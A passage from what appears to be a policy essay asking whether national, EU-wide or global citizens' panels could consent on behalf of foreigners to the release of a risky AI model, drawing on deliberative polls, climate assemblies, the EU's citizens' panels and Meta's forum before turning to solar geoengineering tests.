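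Accurate information about AI could make panel members stricter or more lenient. A member who had assumed that a failure would stay within the host country might become stricter after learning how software spreads. So might one who had assumed that the medicines would reach everybody, after learning that they might not. A member who had thought disaster was certain might become more lenient. To find out whether deliberation had changed members' values, organisers would have to ask about values and factual beliefs separately.

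The poll's results on Iraq bear more directly on consent. Brady and colleagues compared the participants with a control group, a separate sample that was interviewed at about the same time but had not deliberated. Both groups were asked whether the United States should invade if inspectors found evidence of banned weapons that convinced the US but not the UN Security Council. Among participants, 37% said yes, compared with 46% of the control group. If the evidence convinced both the US and the Council, 77% of participants and 73% of the control group supported an invasion. Participants were also more likely to see Iraq as a threat. So deliberation seems to have made them more worried about the danger but less willing to support an invasion on their own country's judgment alone.

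That is encouraging for people abroad, because a panel that deferred to an international body might refuse a release that other countries opposed. But the Security Council represents governments, so its agreement would not have shown that Iraqis consented. The control group were also people who had not gone to Philadelphia, and people willing to spend a weekend discussing foreign policy may have been more interested in other countries to begin with. For aid, hunger and AIDS, Brady and colleagues report only the participants' answers before and after the event, so some of those changes could have other causes, such as the news in the weeks before it.

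A later poll, Europolis, gathered about 350 people from all 27 countries then in the European Union in Brussels in 2009 to discuss climate change and immigration. Participants talked to foreigners face to face, which members of a national panel would not do. If they grew more considerate of other Europeans, meeting them may be why. People from outside the EU, whose immigration they were discussing, did not take part.

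### Two national climate assemblies

Climate policy is a good test of how a national panel treats people abroad, since a country's emissions do most of their damage outside its borders. Britain and France each convened a large panel on climate policy. The British panel, Climate Assembly UK, had 108 members and met in 2020.

At their first weekend, members of Climate Assembly UK wrote 25 principles for cutting emissions, and each then voted for the eight that mattered most to them. *The path to net zero*, the assembly's report, shows that "Fairness within the UK" came second with 65 votes. A principle about considering the country's global impact and being a global leader got 32, and fairness for the most vulnerable people globally got 24. The average across all 25 principles was about 34. If nobody voted for both global principles, 56 members chose one of them, which is the highest possible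 number and still fewer than chose fairness within the UK.

Members were choosing priorities, so a low vote for a principle did not mean they rejected it. They had agreed to include global fairness on the list, and both global principles got more votes than protecting the UK economy, which got 18. Domestic fairness was clearly a priority for more members, but the vote does not show that they cared nothing for people abroad.

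After the vote, organisers displayed the top nine principles in the meeting rooms for the remaining weekends. These included fairness within the UK but neither of the global principles, although members also had the full results on paper. An AI panel could overlook foreigners in the same way without anyone intending it.

The questions put to the British and French panels mattered more. Demski, Cherry and colleagues (2025) compare how the panels worked in *Opening-up or closing-down climate deliberations*. Parliament's committees asked the British members how the UK should reach its legal target of net zero emissions by 2050. The French convention had to find ways to cut emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030 "in the spirit of social justice". The French question was a response to a conflict within France. The phrase about social justice came out of negotiations with campaigners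 after the Yellow Vest protests, which began over a carbon tax and grew into a wider revolt by people who felt ignored by Parisian elites.

Both governments had set a target before the members met. The target largely determined how much damage the country would do abroad, and the members mostly discussed how to share the effort at home. The British members could add proposals near the end. Two of these called for reaching net zero before 2050, which would have reduced the harm to people abroad, but neither won a majority. Demski and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from these votes, because the members had heard no evidence for an earlier date and the whole process assumed a 2050 target.

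The French members had more control over their agenda and were free to go beyond 40%. They proposed a law against ecocide, the large-scale destruction of nature. Such a law could protect people in other countries, but the proposal is weak evidence of how the members weighed those people's interests against their own. Members could also use their control over the agenda to avoid uncomfortable subjects. The organisers dropped a planned discussion of the carbon tax after some members objected.

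A government that wanted its AI panel to approve a release could use this by asking how the country should share the new model's benefits, and the risk to Nairobi would hardly come up. To get the members to consider that risk, a government would have to mention people abroad in the question itself and give the members evidence about them.

### What panels on AI have asked for

The People's Panel on AI had 11 members from England and met in late 2023, around the time of the British government's summit on AI safety. It asked for a global governing body for AI, evidently because its members saw that the issue was too big for one country. But 11 people are far too few to represent a nation, and the members could ask for a global body without giving up anything, such as a medicine or a job in the AI industry, to protect people abroad.

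The 40-member assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland, which met in November 2025, had the same limitation because it was also only advisory. People can easily favour international cooperation in general, but a panel shows how much weight it gives to harm to foreigners only when protecting them would require its own country to give something up.

Researchers could measure how citizens weigh harm to foreigners before any government gives a panel real power. They would recruit several hundred people by lottery, then randomly assign half to deliberate about a fictional AI release and half to answer questions without deliberating. Everyone would privately state the highest risk they would accept of a failure that kills a million residents, and the highest risk they would accept of one that kills a million people abroad. The benefit to the host country would be the same. A member's foreign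 weight is the first risk divided by the second, so if she accepts 1 in 10,000 for residents and 1 in 2,000 for people abroad, her foreign weight is 0.2.

Comparing the two halves would show whether deliberation had changed the weight members gave to foreign deaths. Repeating the questions with ten million deaths would show whether members were responding to the numbers, since a consistent member would accept a tenth of the risk. The researchers could give some groups testimony from a Kenyan doctor and others only a written summary of the danger abroad. If the testimony made little difference, hearings for foreigners would protect them less than supporters of the hearings hope.

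## What the European Citizens' Panels showed about deciding across borders

A Kenyan doctor who testifies before another country's panel has no vote on it. The European Union has gone further by holding panels whose voting members come from many countries. Its largest attempt was the Conference on the Future of Europe, a year of public debate in 2021–22 about what the EU should do and how it should work. The European Parliament, the Council of the EU (which represents national governments) and the European Commission (the EU's executive) ran it jointly. The panels could only make recommendations, but their members had to agree on them with people from other countries who spoke other languages.

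### How 800 people made 178 recommendations

According to the Conference on the Future of Europe's *Report on the Final Outcome* (2022), polling institutes in the 27 member countries picked about 800 EU citizens, mostly by calling random telephone numbers. The organisers divided them into four panels of 200. In *Study on the Citizens’ Panels*, an evaluation for the Commission, Jones, Migliavacca and colleagues (2022) counted 704 people at the first round of meetings, 702 at the second and 675 at the third. Poland should have had 15 members on each panel but had fewer than ten by the end.

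| Panel | Subjects | Recommendations adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Economy, jobs, education, culture, digital technology | 48 |
| 2 | Democracy, rights, the rule of law, security | 39 |
| 3 | Climate, environment, health | 51 |
| 4 | The EU's role in the world, migration | 40 |

The organisers divided the seats among countries by degressive proportionality, as the European Parliament does. Larger countries get more seats, but fewer per inhabitant. Each panel also had to include at least one man and one woman from every country. As a result, a person in Malta had about a 16 in a million chance of a seat, while a person in Germany, France, Italy or Spain had less than 1.5 in a million. If seats had been strictly proportional to population, Germany, France and Italy would have filled half of them, and Malta, Luxembourg and Cyprus would each have averaged less than one seat per panel.

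The rule for allocating seats is a compromise between treating people equally and treating countries equally. Weighting seats by stakes would not give Maltese citizens ten times as many seats per person as Germans, because they do not have ten times as much at stake in EU policy.

Each panel met for three weekends. On the first, in Strasbourg, members listed the issues they cared about and grouped them into themes. On the second, held online, they heard from experts and drafted general aims. They met for the third in Dublin, Florence, Warsaw or Maastricht, where they turned those aims into recommendations. They did most of this work in subgroups of 12 to 14 people, with interpretation between four or five languages. Meetings of a whole panel had interpretation in all 24 official EU languages.

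On the last day, the whole panel voted on each recommendation, which needed 70% of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. If all 200 members voted, 61 could defeat a recommendation. Germany then held 96 of the Parliament's 705 seats, equivalent to about 27 on a panel of 200. No country's members, even Germany's, could block a recommendation alone, and any of these groups could be outvoted.

The high threshold made it harder to help minorities. Jones and colleagues report that none of the three draft recommendations concerning minorities reached 70%. An AI panel could avoid this problem by requiring a large majority to approve a release but only a simple majority to attach a safeguard for people abroad.

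### From the panels to 49 proposals

At its first weekend, before drafting anything, each panel chose 20 members by lot from those who volunteered to represent it in the Conference's plenary, where they later defended its recommendations. These 80 people made up about 18% of the plenary. They joined 108 members of the European Parliament, 108 members of national parliaments and representatives of governments, the Commission, regions, unions, employers and civil society. Each of the plenary's main groups had a right to object to a proposal.

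Politicians were much better prepared for this stage than the panel members. Some politicians used their speaking time for their own causes or left halfway through, and at one session all 80 panel members stood up in protest at not being heard. In response, the organisers gave the panel members more speaking time and more preparation.

The plenary finished with 49 proposals. Jones and colleagues found that every recommendation the panels had adopted contributed to these proposals in some form, but the content sometimes changed a great deal. For example, Panel 2 had asked politicians to represent citizens more responsibly and to engage people of all ages. The final text cites this request as one basis for giving citizens a greater say in who becomes Commission president, possibly through a direct election, which a French national panel had explicitly requested. The plenary dropped a recommendation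 to lower the voting age to 16 after a long dispute, but recommendations to give the European Parliament more power survived largely intact.

Officials could stretch an AI panel's approval in the same way, for example by turning "yes, if hospitals abroad have working backup systems" into "yes, with attention to resilience". To prevent this, the panel should vote on the exact conditions that will bind the developer.

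The three institutions promised only to examine the proposals, each within its own powers. Within weeks, the Parliament called for a convention to revise the EU's treaties and cited the proposals in support. The Conference had also asked for regular citizen panels with a legally binding framework, according to Bürgerrat's *European future with citizens' panels*. The Commission began holding regular panels, but they remained advisory.

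### Did members argue as nationals or as Europeans?

The evidence on this is mostly indirect. In the subgroups that Jones and colleagues observed, members usually argued from things like personal experience. Some later told interviewers that they had come to understand the difficulties of people in other EU countries and felt part of something shared. After the final weekend, 75% said their image of the EU had improved. Fiket, Olsen and Trenz studied group discussions in the earlier Europolis poll and also found that participants could debate across languages and came to see themselves as citizens of a shared political community.

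However, the people who accepted an invitation were probably more European in outlook to begin with. In six countries, 1% or fewer of those contacted agreed to take part, and the recruiters did not ask about political attitudes. In a survey by Jones and colleagues, 67% of the members who responded had a positive image of the EU, compared with 45% of the EU population. The gap may partly reflect the first weekend in Strasbourg, which took place before the survey, and the survey's response rate of only 61%. Still, the organisers of any cross-border panel on AI would have to worry that people with strong national loyalties would decline to take part.

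National differences persisted. *Using the Conference on the Future of Europe* (2025), a study based on one observer's notes from Panel 2, describes Swedish and Romanian members misunderstanding each other because they had very different ideas of a welfare state. During breaks, when there were no interpreters, people mostly gathered with others who spoke their language.

Interpretation also slowed the debate, and the interpreters' even voices removed much of the speakers' anger and irony. The study suggests that this may have made discussion more equal, because forceful speakers lost some of their advantage. Even so, in nine of the 12 subgroups that Jones and colleagues observed online, at least one member never spoke.

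Translating written drafts was harder. Facilitators typed members' ideas into a spreadsheet that translated them automatically, and one French speaker's "égalité" (equality) came back as "émancipation". If an AI panel's text called a risk "acceptable", members who spoke different languages might vote for different things. They would be less likely to disagree about the meaning of a probability such as "one in a million".

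The members' sense of a common interest often stopped at the EU's border. Panel 1 recommended a tax incentive to discourage companies from moving jobs outside Europe. Panel 4 wanted more financial support for strategic goods made in Europe, to reduce dependence on the rest of the world. Neither recommendation was hostile to foreigners, and Panel 4 also chose "migration from a human perspective" as one of its themes. But nobody on Panel 1 represented the workers in countries such as Kenya who might have got the jobs it wanted to keep in Europe.

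### Who chose the questions and the experts

The institutions chose the subjects of the four panels, and members could set their own priorities only within those subjects. The European Policy Centre's *1st CoFoE Citizens Panel* notes that the subjects reflected existing EU policy priorities. Organisers then assigned members to subgroups, often on topics they had not picked.

Most of the experts were academics or specialists in EU policy. Jones and colleagues found that members heard about farmers, businesses and international workers but not from them. The schedule left members no real chance to call a second round of witnesses. At the last weekend, they could send in factual questions, but staff of the three institutions checked each draft answer for accuracy and neutrality before members saw it. Observers did not see facilitators push their own opinions to any significant extent, and most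 members found the process impartial. Even so, it would be unacceptable for the developer, or a government that wanted the release, to check the answers given to a panel on AI about the model's dangers.

### The later panels on virtual worlds and AI

Between late 2022 and 2025, the Commission held six more panels of EU citizens, on food waste, virtual worlds, studying abroad, energy efficiency, hatred in society and the EU budget. In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, Antoine Vergne cites the ten EU panels as proof that citizens can deliberate across Europe, and proposes similar bodies to oversee advanced AI. The panels support his claim about deliberation, but they are much weaker evidence that such bodies could oversee AI, because none of them had the power to block anyone's actions.

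Petit and Oleart (2026) attended every session of the two panels closest to AI and compare them in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. The first, in 2023, brought together 150 people from across the EU to discuss virtual worlds, which are computer-generated spaces where people interact through digital characters. The Commission asked them what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds". The question assumed such worlds would be developed and left no room to ask whether they should be.

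Commission staff were the largest group among the experts at the citizens' panel on virtual worlds, followed by academics and then by companies and IT consultants. At one session the organisers played a promotional video from the carmaker Renault about its virtual factory, without presenting a critical view. Of the panel's 23 recommendations, only one mentioned binding legislation and only one mentioned penalties for companies. Three months later the Commission published its policy on virtual worlds, which acknowledged the panel but, according to Petit and Oleart, used the recommendations mainly to support the Commission's own arguments.

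The second panel, held in 2024, was about AI, and all 60 of its members were Belgian. Belgium's government convened it while chairing the Council of the EU, to inform the Belgian contribution to a debate on the EU's priorities for the next five years. The EU institutions had already agreed on the AI Act. In nine general messages, the members expressed worry about AI's risks but mostly called for Europe to compete and lead.

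This was a national panel considering a decision that would affect other countries, much like the panel in the host country. Although Belgians are about 2.6% of the EU's population, Germans and Poles had little reason to object, because the panel advised only one government and their own governments also had votes in the Council. But the patients in Nairobi have no government with a vote on whether the host country releases a model.

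Petit and Oleart observed organisers influencing the AI panel in several ways. The organisers gave members no introductory briefing and invited no critics from trade unions or digital rights groups. When members turned out to be quite critical of AI, the organisers changed the choice of experts for the last session to "re-balance" the discussion. A moderator also interrupted a member who asked why a session on AI in war had covered Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI against Palestinians. But an expert later briefly acknowledged the point.

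Petit and Oleart conclude that both panels were "citizenwashing", meaning that they gave public approval to policies that officials and large technology companies had already shaped. The best evidence for this is the narrow question and the late change of experts, which show organisers limiting what members could consider. The similarity between the panels' results and EU policy is weaker evidence, since well-informed citizens might have agreed with the policy anyway. A developer abroad would have even more reason to limit what a panel could consider if the panel's consent were worth billions.

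Some politicians share these doubts about the Commission's panels. JCMS Blog's *Consulting Citizens?*, which reports on a study of politicians' views, warns that the panels' recommendations are only loosely connected to where decisions are made. It suggests, among other remedies, including members of national parliaments and the European Parliament in cross-border panels.

### What the EU had that the world lacks

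The Conference's organisers could draw on an existing cross-border public. Everyone they recruited was an EU citizen, a status that comes with nationality of a member country and includes a vote in European Parliament elections. All 27 countries had ratified treaties that let common institutions make law for them, and the heads of three of those institutions signed the declaration that set up the Conference. The panels therefore had indirect authorisation from every country involved, though only to give advice.

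The EU also had money and staff. Its institutions spend almost €1 billion a year on translation and interpreting, and the panels used the Parliament's interpreters. If a recommendation became EU law, the EU's Court of Justice could enforce it against any member government.

These institutions also made it easier for a small country to accept being outvoted on a panel. Malta's few panel members could not stop a recommendation they disliked, but Malta still had members of the European Parliament, a minister in the Council and a veto over treaty changes. A Kenyan outvoted on a world panel would have none of these protections. If the panel approved a dangerous model, the presence of a few Kenyan members would make the decision look more legitimate even though they could not have prevented it.

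Even the EU's method of sharing out seats would be hard for a global panel to copy, because there is no world parliament whose formula it could borrow. Guaranteeing one man and one woman from each of the UN's 193 member states would take 386 seats, before adding any for larger populations. A worldwide lottery without this guarantee would leave most countries with no member on a panel of 150.

People outside the EU had very little part in the Conference, even though its subjects included trade, foreign aid and migration. They could post ideas on its website, and the plenary invited representatives from Ukraine and the Western Balkans, but the panel on migration had no seats for people hoping to migrate. It also had none for the more than 20 million EU residents who were not EU citizens, although EU law applied to them. The all-affected principle would give both groups a say, and the all-subjected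 principle would include at least the residents.

The same was true of technology. Petit and Oleart point out that the Belgian panel never discussed the exploited workers, mostly in poorer countries, whose labour AI systems rely on. An EU-wide panel on frontier AI would be an improvement for a Maltese citizen who would otherwise depend on a panel of Germans, but it would do much less for people in Nairobi. The EU has about 5% of the world's population, barely more than the 4% who live in the host country.

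## The global citizens' assemblies of 2021 and 2026

An EU-wide panel leaves out about 95% of humanity. In 2021 and 2026, civil society groups tried to represent everyone by choosing about 100 people from around the world. Both assemblies discussed climate change, not AI, and could only make recommendations. But they are the best evidence so far on whether strangers from rich and poor countries can weigh a shared danger together, and whether their agreement could count as agreement by the whole world.

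### Why a lottery and not an election

In *Toward a Deliberative Global Citizens' Assembly* (2011), Dryzek, Bächtiger and Milewicz argued for such an assembly a decade before anyone tried one. They agreed with campaigners for an elected world parliament that international institutions are undemocratic, but thought choosing members by lottery would work better than electing them.

De Pryck, Chalaye and colleagues, in *The Global Climate Assembly* (2025), summarise why advocates of a global assembly prefer choosing its members by lot to electing them. The United States would probably resist an elected parliament that seemed to rival its own. China, which has no history of competitive national elections, might see a world election as a threat to its sovereignty. Each elected member would have a constituency so large and varied that it could hardly hold her to account, and she would be tempted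 to promote her own country's interests. A lottery needs no election campaign, and members chosen by lot have less reason to act as national delegates.

Vlerick argues in *Towards Global Cooperation* (2020) that elections encourage governments to put national interests first. A politician who accepts costly emissions cuts may lose the next election, so every government is tempted to let others pay. People chosen by lottery don't face re-election, so they are freer to consider the long term and other countries. The argument also applies to frontier AI, because panel members chosen by lottery, unlike ministers, don't answer to voters who wanted the profits from a delayed model.

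However, the independence from voters that makes these members more impartial also weakens their claim to consent for anyone, because voters gave them no authority. Governments would also tolerate the assembly partly because it could not overrule them. Dryzek and colleagues proposed it as a complement to existing institutions, and it could be purely advisory. If it could stop an American company from releasing a model, the United States would have much the same reason to resist it as to resist an elected parliament.

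Vlerick accepts that an advisory assembly would have no formal power over states, but he thinks that if it gained legitimacy, governments could come under pressure to follow its advice. That could happen only if a large part of the world's public had heard of the assembly.

### A lottery on a map

Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* explains how the organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis began by drawing places, because nobody has a list of the world's eight billion people from which to draw names. A computer picked 100 points on a world map using a NASA database of population density, so a point was far more likely to land in Lagos than in the Sahara.

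The organisers then looked for a community organisation near each point, such as a library, sports club or faith group. This "community host" recruited a handful of local candidates, ideally by knocking on doors or talking to people in the street. The hosts recruited 675 candidates in all, and a second draw took one from each point so that the final 100 would match the world's population in gender, age, education and attitude to climate change.

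If a country has a share *s* of the world's population and *n* points fall independently, the chance that at least one lands there is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. A country of 5 million has about 0.06% of the world's 8.3 billion people. With 100 points, it has about a 6% chance of having any members.

| Country's population | Chance of any member, assembly of 100 | Assembly of 1,000 | Assembly of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
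| 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 6% |
| 500,000 | 0.6% | 6% | 26% |
| 5 million | 6% | 45% | 95% |
| 57 million (roughly Kenya) | 50% | 99.9% | Almost certain |

The organisers capped the number of points in the most populous countries, which slightly improves other countries' odds. They also hope to hold a 1,000-person assembly one day, but even then a country of 5 million would more likely than not have no member.

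*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) lists where the 100 points fell. China and India got 18 each, and 49 countries and territories got at least one, including Singapore and the Palestinian territories, which have roughly 5 million people each. Kenya, Japan and Mexico got none, although Japan and Mexico each have more than 120 million people. The draw also missed Haiti, the Bahamas and the Pacific islands, where climate change does some of its worst damage.

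This doesn't make the lottery unfair to individuals. A person in Kenya had about the same chance of a seat as a person in China, whereas chances in the EU's panels differed widely between countries. But no point landed in Kenya, and nobody in the room knew the country's hospitals or farms. Even if a point had landed there, one person could not have resembled 57 million people in all the ways that matter.

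The last step was also less random than the first. The organisers required at least two degrees of separation between hosts and candidates, so that hosts could not recruit their own friends. Curato and colleagues found that some hosts still recruited friends, friends' relatives, or people they knew from language courses or charity work. The pandemic had ruled out door-knocking in many places. Hosts in some authoritarian countries found it hard to approach strangers about a political event, and one host in a Latin American city thought recruiting in the street was too dangerous.

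These are good excuses, but the result was that people with connections to community groups had a better chance of being chosen than their neighbours. A worldwide panel on AI would have the same problem, and its members might be people who already trusted the organisations that invited them.

### Sixty-eight hours online

The members met on Zoom for 68 hours over 11 weeks, from October to December 2021, mostly in groups of four to six with a facilitator and a notetaker. According to the organisers' own report, Global Assembly (2022), 99 of the planned 100 people took part and 98 stayed to the end. That is high retention for a group in which about a third had never been to school or had left before the age of 12, and some lived with war or daily power cuts.

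Their question was how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way". They answered with a *People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth*, in which they called on governments to enforce the Paris Agreement and to share responsibility according to each country's means and past emissions. They also asked for a human right to a healthy environment and for laws against ecocide.

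Members presented a draft of the declaration on 1 November at COP26, that year's UN climate conference in Glasgow. They approved the final text on 18 December, after the conference had ended.

In the organisers' surveys, 95% of members agreed that others respected what they said even when they disagreed. *A Global Citizens' Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, by two of the organisers (Mellier and Wilson, 2023), reports that the share who felt they understood other people's perspectives very well rose from 28% to 60%. These answers suggest that people from very different countries can get along and learn from one another, but they do not show that members examined one another's arguments.

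### What the evaluators saw

Curato and colleagues looked more closely, interviewing 48 people, including members, hosts, facilitators and organisers, observing sessions, reading transcripts and running surveys. (De Pryck and colleagues, a smaller group from the same team, later reported 63 interviews.) The team had taken no part in decisions about the assembly's design, but it was not wholly independent. The University of Canberra centre that led the evaluation was a founding partner of the assembly, and Nicole Curato had chaired an advisory committee. These ties might have been expected to make the evaluators lenient, so their criticisms carry some weight. But they chose to interview mainly disadvantaged members, so they may have heard about more problems than they would have from a random sample.

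One member from Southeast Asia lived on an island with a Chinese-owned coal power plant and wanted to bring this up in a small group, but kept quiet to avoid hurting a Chinese member's feelings. A Kenyan sitting beside residents of the host country might hold back in the same way. A private vote would protect her from awkwardness, but the other members would still not hear her reasons.

Members were often polite and described their groups as happy and harmonious, and Curato and colleagues saw few exchanges in which people tested each other's reasons. Exceptions included a disagreement over how fast to phase out coal. Many members thought of the assembly as a school, with facilitators as teachers and other members as classmates. One member from central Africa trusted the experts and facilitators but nothing that fellow members said.

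Most experts appeared in recorded videos, so members could not question them. When one member asked why a witness had spoken only about women artisans on her island, nobody present could answer. Facilitators had to cover a lot of material in each three-hour session, and one felt that members were just rephrasing the information booklet.

The range of opinion was also narrow. The organisers deliberately recruited people who did not regard climate change as a global crisis, and these people made up 32% of members. Yet Curato and colleagues found no climate denial in the group discussions they analysed. De Pryck and colleagues suggest that the recruitment question partly explains this, because "crisis" translates differently across languages and answering "no" does not necessarily mean denying climate change.

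Radical criticism of capitalism was also absent, and members said little about adapting to climate change, although adaptation is urgent for many poor countries. This was probably because the expert committee that advised on the materials had decided to focus on what governments could do in the next five years, which sidelined longer-term ideas such as shrinking rich economies. As on the EU's panels, a small group had limited what members would consider, even though the members came from 49 countries.

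Language made members unequal, because the organisers used English as the common language and 64% of members needed a translator. Some translators cut long stories down to a sentence, and a member from South Asia who understood Hindi noticed one translator adding opinions that the speaker had not expressed. Native English speakers could reply at once while others waited, and many members felt intimidated.

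The organisers promised every member $600, but taking part was much harder for some members than for others. One woman in South America travelled 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach her host's internet connection, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. A member in a conflict zone asked the translator to come to their home because going out would have broken a curfew.

It was also unclear who ran the assembly. Ten people made the main decisions, six of them from Europe, although most members came from poorer countries. No independent board dealt with complaints, and in a few cases members did not receive their money. A host who chased a late payment told the evaluators, "I don't know who's in charge". If a body like this had power over an AI release worth billions, members and developers would need to know who chose the witnesses, who held the money and who could remove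 them.

### What reached the negotiators in Glasgow

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, praised the 2021 assembly, as did Scotland's first minister and the British president of COP26. The assembly also won speaking slots at several events around the conference.

De Pryck and colleagues looked for signs that the assembly had affected the negotiations, such as a state or group endorsing the declaration, or the conference adding an agenda item or making a decision in response. None of these happened. Mellier and Wilson concede that the assembly's impact on institutions was probably limited.

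One reason is that nobody in power had asked for the assembly. A government or parliament usually sets the question for a national assembly and promises some kind of reply. Mellier and Wilson say that the usual political mandate "does not apply" at world level, because no one is in charge there. They also wanted the assembly to be independent so that no government could steer it, but this meant that no government was obliged to answer.

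The 2021 assembly's question was also too broad. The resulting declaration consisted largely of general principles, so even a negotiator who agreed with all of it would not have known which clause of a treaty to change. A vote on one AI release would avoid this problem, but it would give outsiders more reason to try to influence the members, which was hardly a concern in 2021.

### The 2026 assembly on food and climate

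The second assembly had a narrower question: what changes, "if any", should people make to how they grow, share, eat and use food, so that everyone has enough while the world tackles climate change? The words "if any" allowed members to answer that nothing should change, which the European Commission's question about virtual worlds did not. The question covered the impacts of climate change as well as its causes, which gave members more room to consider adaptation.

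The organisers also changed the lottery. Global Assemblies' *The Civic Assembly* describes a draw of 105 points that limited the number from any country or UN region, favoured including at least 60 countries, and gave slightly better odds to people in the countries most vulnerable to climate change. Members met online for 42 hours between January and March 2026, in 14 sessions over seven weeks.

Giving vulnerable countries extra weight fits the idea that people with more at stake should have more say, though it has critics. Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy, quotes the Oxford researcher Farsan Ghassim on proposals for UN citizens' assemblies: "Any deviation from randomness chips away at legitimacy". Ghassim has a point, because whoever sets the weights can influence the result. But a strictly equal draw of 100 people will usually miss the small island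 states altogether, and they could reasonably object. A modest adjustment seems defensible if the organisers publish it before the draw and do not choose it to favour a particular answer.

The results come from the organisers, one of whom, Rich Wilson, gives the fullest account in *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (Democracy Without Borders, 2026). Members agreed on 22 "calls to action", each with at least 85% support. They wanted at least three-quarters of farm subsidies to reward sustainable practice instead of output. They also voted to protect forests and phase down industrial animal farming, and they refused to put the burden on individual shoppers.

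These calls are more specific than the 2021 declaration, and some would cost powerful industries a lot of money. So a world assembly can agree on more than uncontroversial general statements.

The 85% figure is harder to interpret. The German campaign group Mehr Demokratie says in *Climate and food from a global perspective* that members reached consensus, but if all 105 voted, 15 could have opposed any given call. High support may mean that people from very different countries converged once they had studied the evidence. It may also mean that they dropped or softened whatever divided them, or that they were as reluctant to disagree as the members in 2021. To tell these explanations apart, someone would need to compare early drafts with the final text and interview the members who voted no.

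Wilson also reports that support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal farming rose by 29 percentage points during the sessions, equivalent to about 30 members changing their minds. He writes that nobody engineered this, and there is no sign that anyone did. But the organisers designed the sessions, and a one-sided briefing could produce the same shift as a good argument. The assembly also had no control group like the one in the 2003 Deliberative Poll, so it is hard to tell how much of the change it caused.

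### From the assembly to COP31

Unlike the 2021 assembly, the 2026 assembly had a government with an interest in it. Its organisers were supporting Brazil's efforts to create a citizens' track within the UN climate conferences. Wilson says the calls would "aim to feed into" the UN process, with the backing of a coalition that includes Brazil.

Brazil's support for a citizens' track does not commit it to what citizens recommend. It is a major food producer and the world's largest exporter of beef, so phasing down industrial animal farming would be expensive for it. Brazil also no longer held the presidency, which it had for COP30. Turkey was the host of COP31, which *Climate Change*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), lists for 9 to 20 November 2026 in Antalya. Farming was still relevant to that summit, because FAO planned to promote changes to farming there as a climate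 solution.

It is not yet clear whether negotiators in Antalya took up any of the 22 calls. A sensible test would be to look for the same signs that De Pryck and colleagues looked for in Glasgow: a state endorsing the calls themselves, a new agenda item, or a decision that follows one of the calls. Even a decision that matched a call might have been made without it, since many environmental groups were already asking for similar things.

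### Meta's forum of nearly 6,500 people

In December 2022, Meta held a forum with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on how to deal with bullying and harassment in virtual reality. Far more people took part than in either assembly, nearly 6,500 in 32 countries.

The larger number allows more precise estimates of opinion. If a random sample splits evenly on a question, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way for 100 people and about one point for 6,500. Dividing 6,500 people equally among 32 countries would give about 200 per country and a margin of about seven points for each, which is enough to detect large differences between countries. A forum of this size could show whether Kenyans would accept much less risk from an AI release than residents of the host country would. An assembly of 105 would have at most one Kenyan, too few for that comparison.

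But a forum in 32 countries gives people in the other 160 or so no chance of a place, however many seats it has, whereas the climate assemblies' lotteries were meant to reach everyone.

Another difference from the climate assemblies was that Meta could act on what people told it, because it was asking about its own products. This made the forum more likely to change something, but only if Meta wanted the change, since the company had chosen the question and could ignore the answer. A developer could hold a similar forum on a dangerous model, publish the results if people approved, and say very little if they did not. To prevent this, it would have to commit before the forum met to publishing the results and to abandoning the release if people rejected it.

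### Whom the members spoke for

In a foreword to the evaluation by Curato and colleagues, John Dryzek argues that people should compare the 2021 assembly with existing alternatives and not only with an ideal. The UN's public consultations have been haphazard, and the charities that speak for the world's citizens are mostly based in rich countries. By that standard the assembly did well. It put a farmer from Bihar, India, on the programme at COP26 to describe what floods and droughts had done to her crops, and people like her are seldom heard at such conferences.

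That is a good argument for listening to such an assembly, but it does not give the assembly authority to consent. The evaluation's glossary says that members "represented only themselves", though together they approximated a sample of humanity. No parliament or electorate had authorised them, and their resemblance to the world's population is not a substitute for that.

No one could read the world's silence as tacit approval either, because almost everyone the members might have spoken for had never heard of them. The assembly had nothing like the heavy media coverage that Landemore had in mind. The evaluators found 56 online articles in English about the 2021 assembly, and its Twitter account had 2,225 followers.

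An assembly with real power would need governments or voters to authorise it beforehand, and some proposals for a global assembly on AI try to arrange this. Its members would also face pressure that neither climate assembly had to withstand. Nobody had much reason to bribe or threaten a member in 2021, because members' votes could not stop a coal plant. Members whose votes could stop an AI model worth billions would need their names protected, and their translators and community hosts would need protection too.

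Suppose that 105 people chosen from the whole world heard the evidence on the risky model and voted 90 to 15 to release it. Their vote would be much better evidence than a national panel's vote about what informed people in other countries would accept, and a government that ignored a vote against release would need a strong justification. The patients in Nairobi would still not have consented. There is only about an even chance that the 105 would include a Kenyan, who would in any case be speaking only for herself.

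## Solar geoengineering tests and the people outside the host country who objected

People have had to decide whether particular solar geoengineering projects could go ahead, a kind of decision that neither climate assembly had to make. Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back to space. The most studied method is to spread fine particles in the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world by about 0.5°C for a few years, according to DW's *Why scientists warn of privately funded geoengineering* (2026). Winds would carry the particles around the globe, so a country that released enough of them would change the weather in every other country.

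Small solar geoengineering tests are harmless and don't change anyone's weather, but people have objected to them because they may bring the technology closer to use. These disputes are the closest existing parallel to a national panel on frontier AI, because in both cases one country decides whether to allow a step within its borders toward a technology that would affect everyone once finished.

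### A balloon over Kiruna

In the 2010s, David Keith and Frank Keutsch of Harvard University began planning the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx. According to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*, a balloon would carry between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of particles, mainly calcium carbonate (the main ingredient of chalk), into the stratosphere. Instruments would then measure how the particles spread, so the scientists could check their computer simulations.

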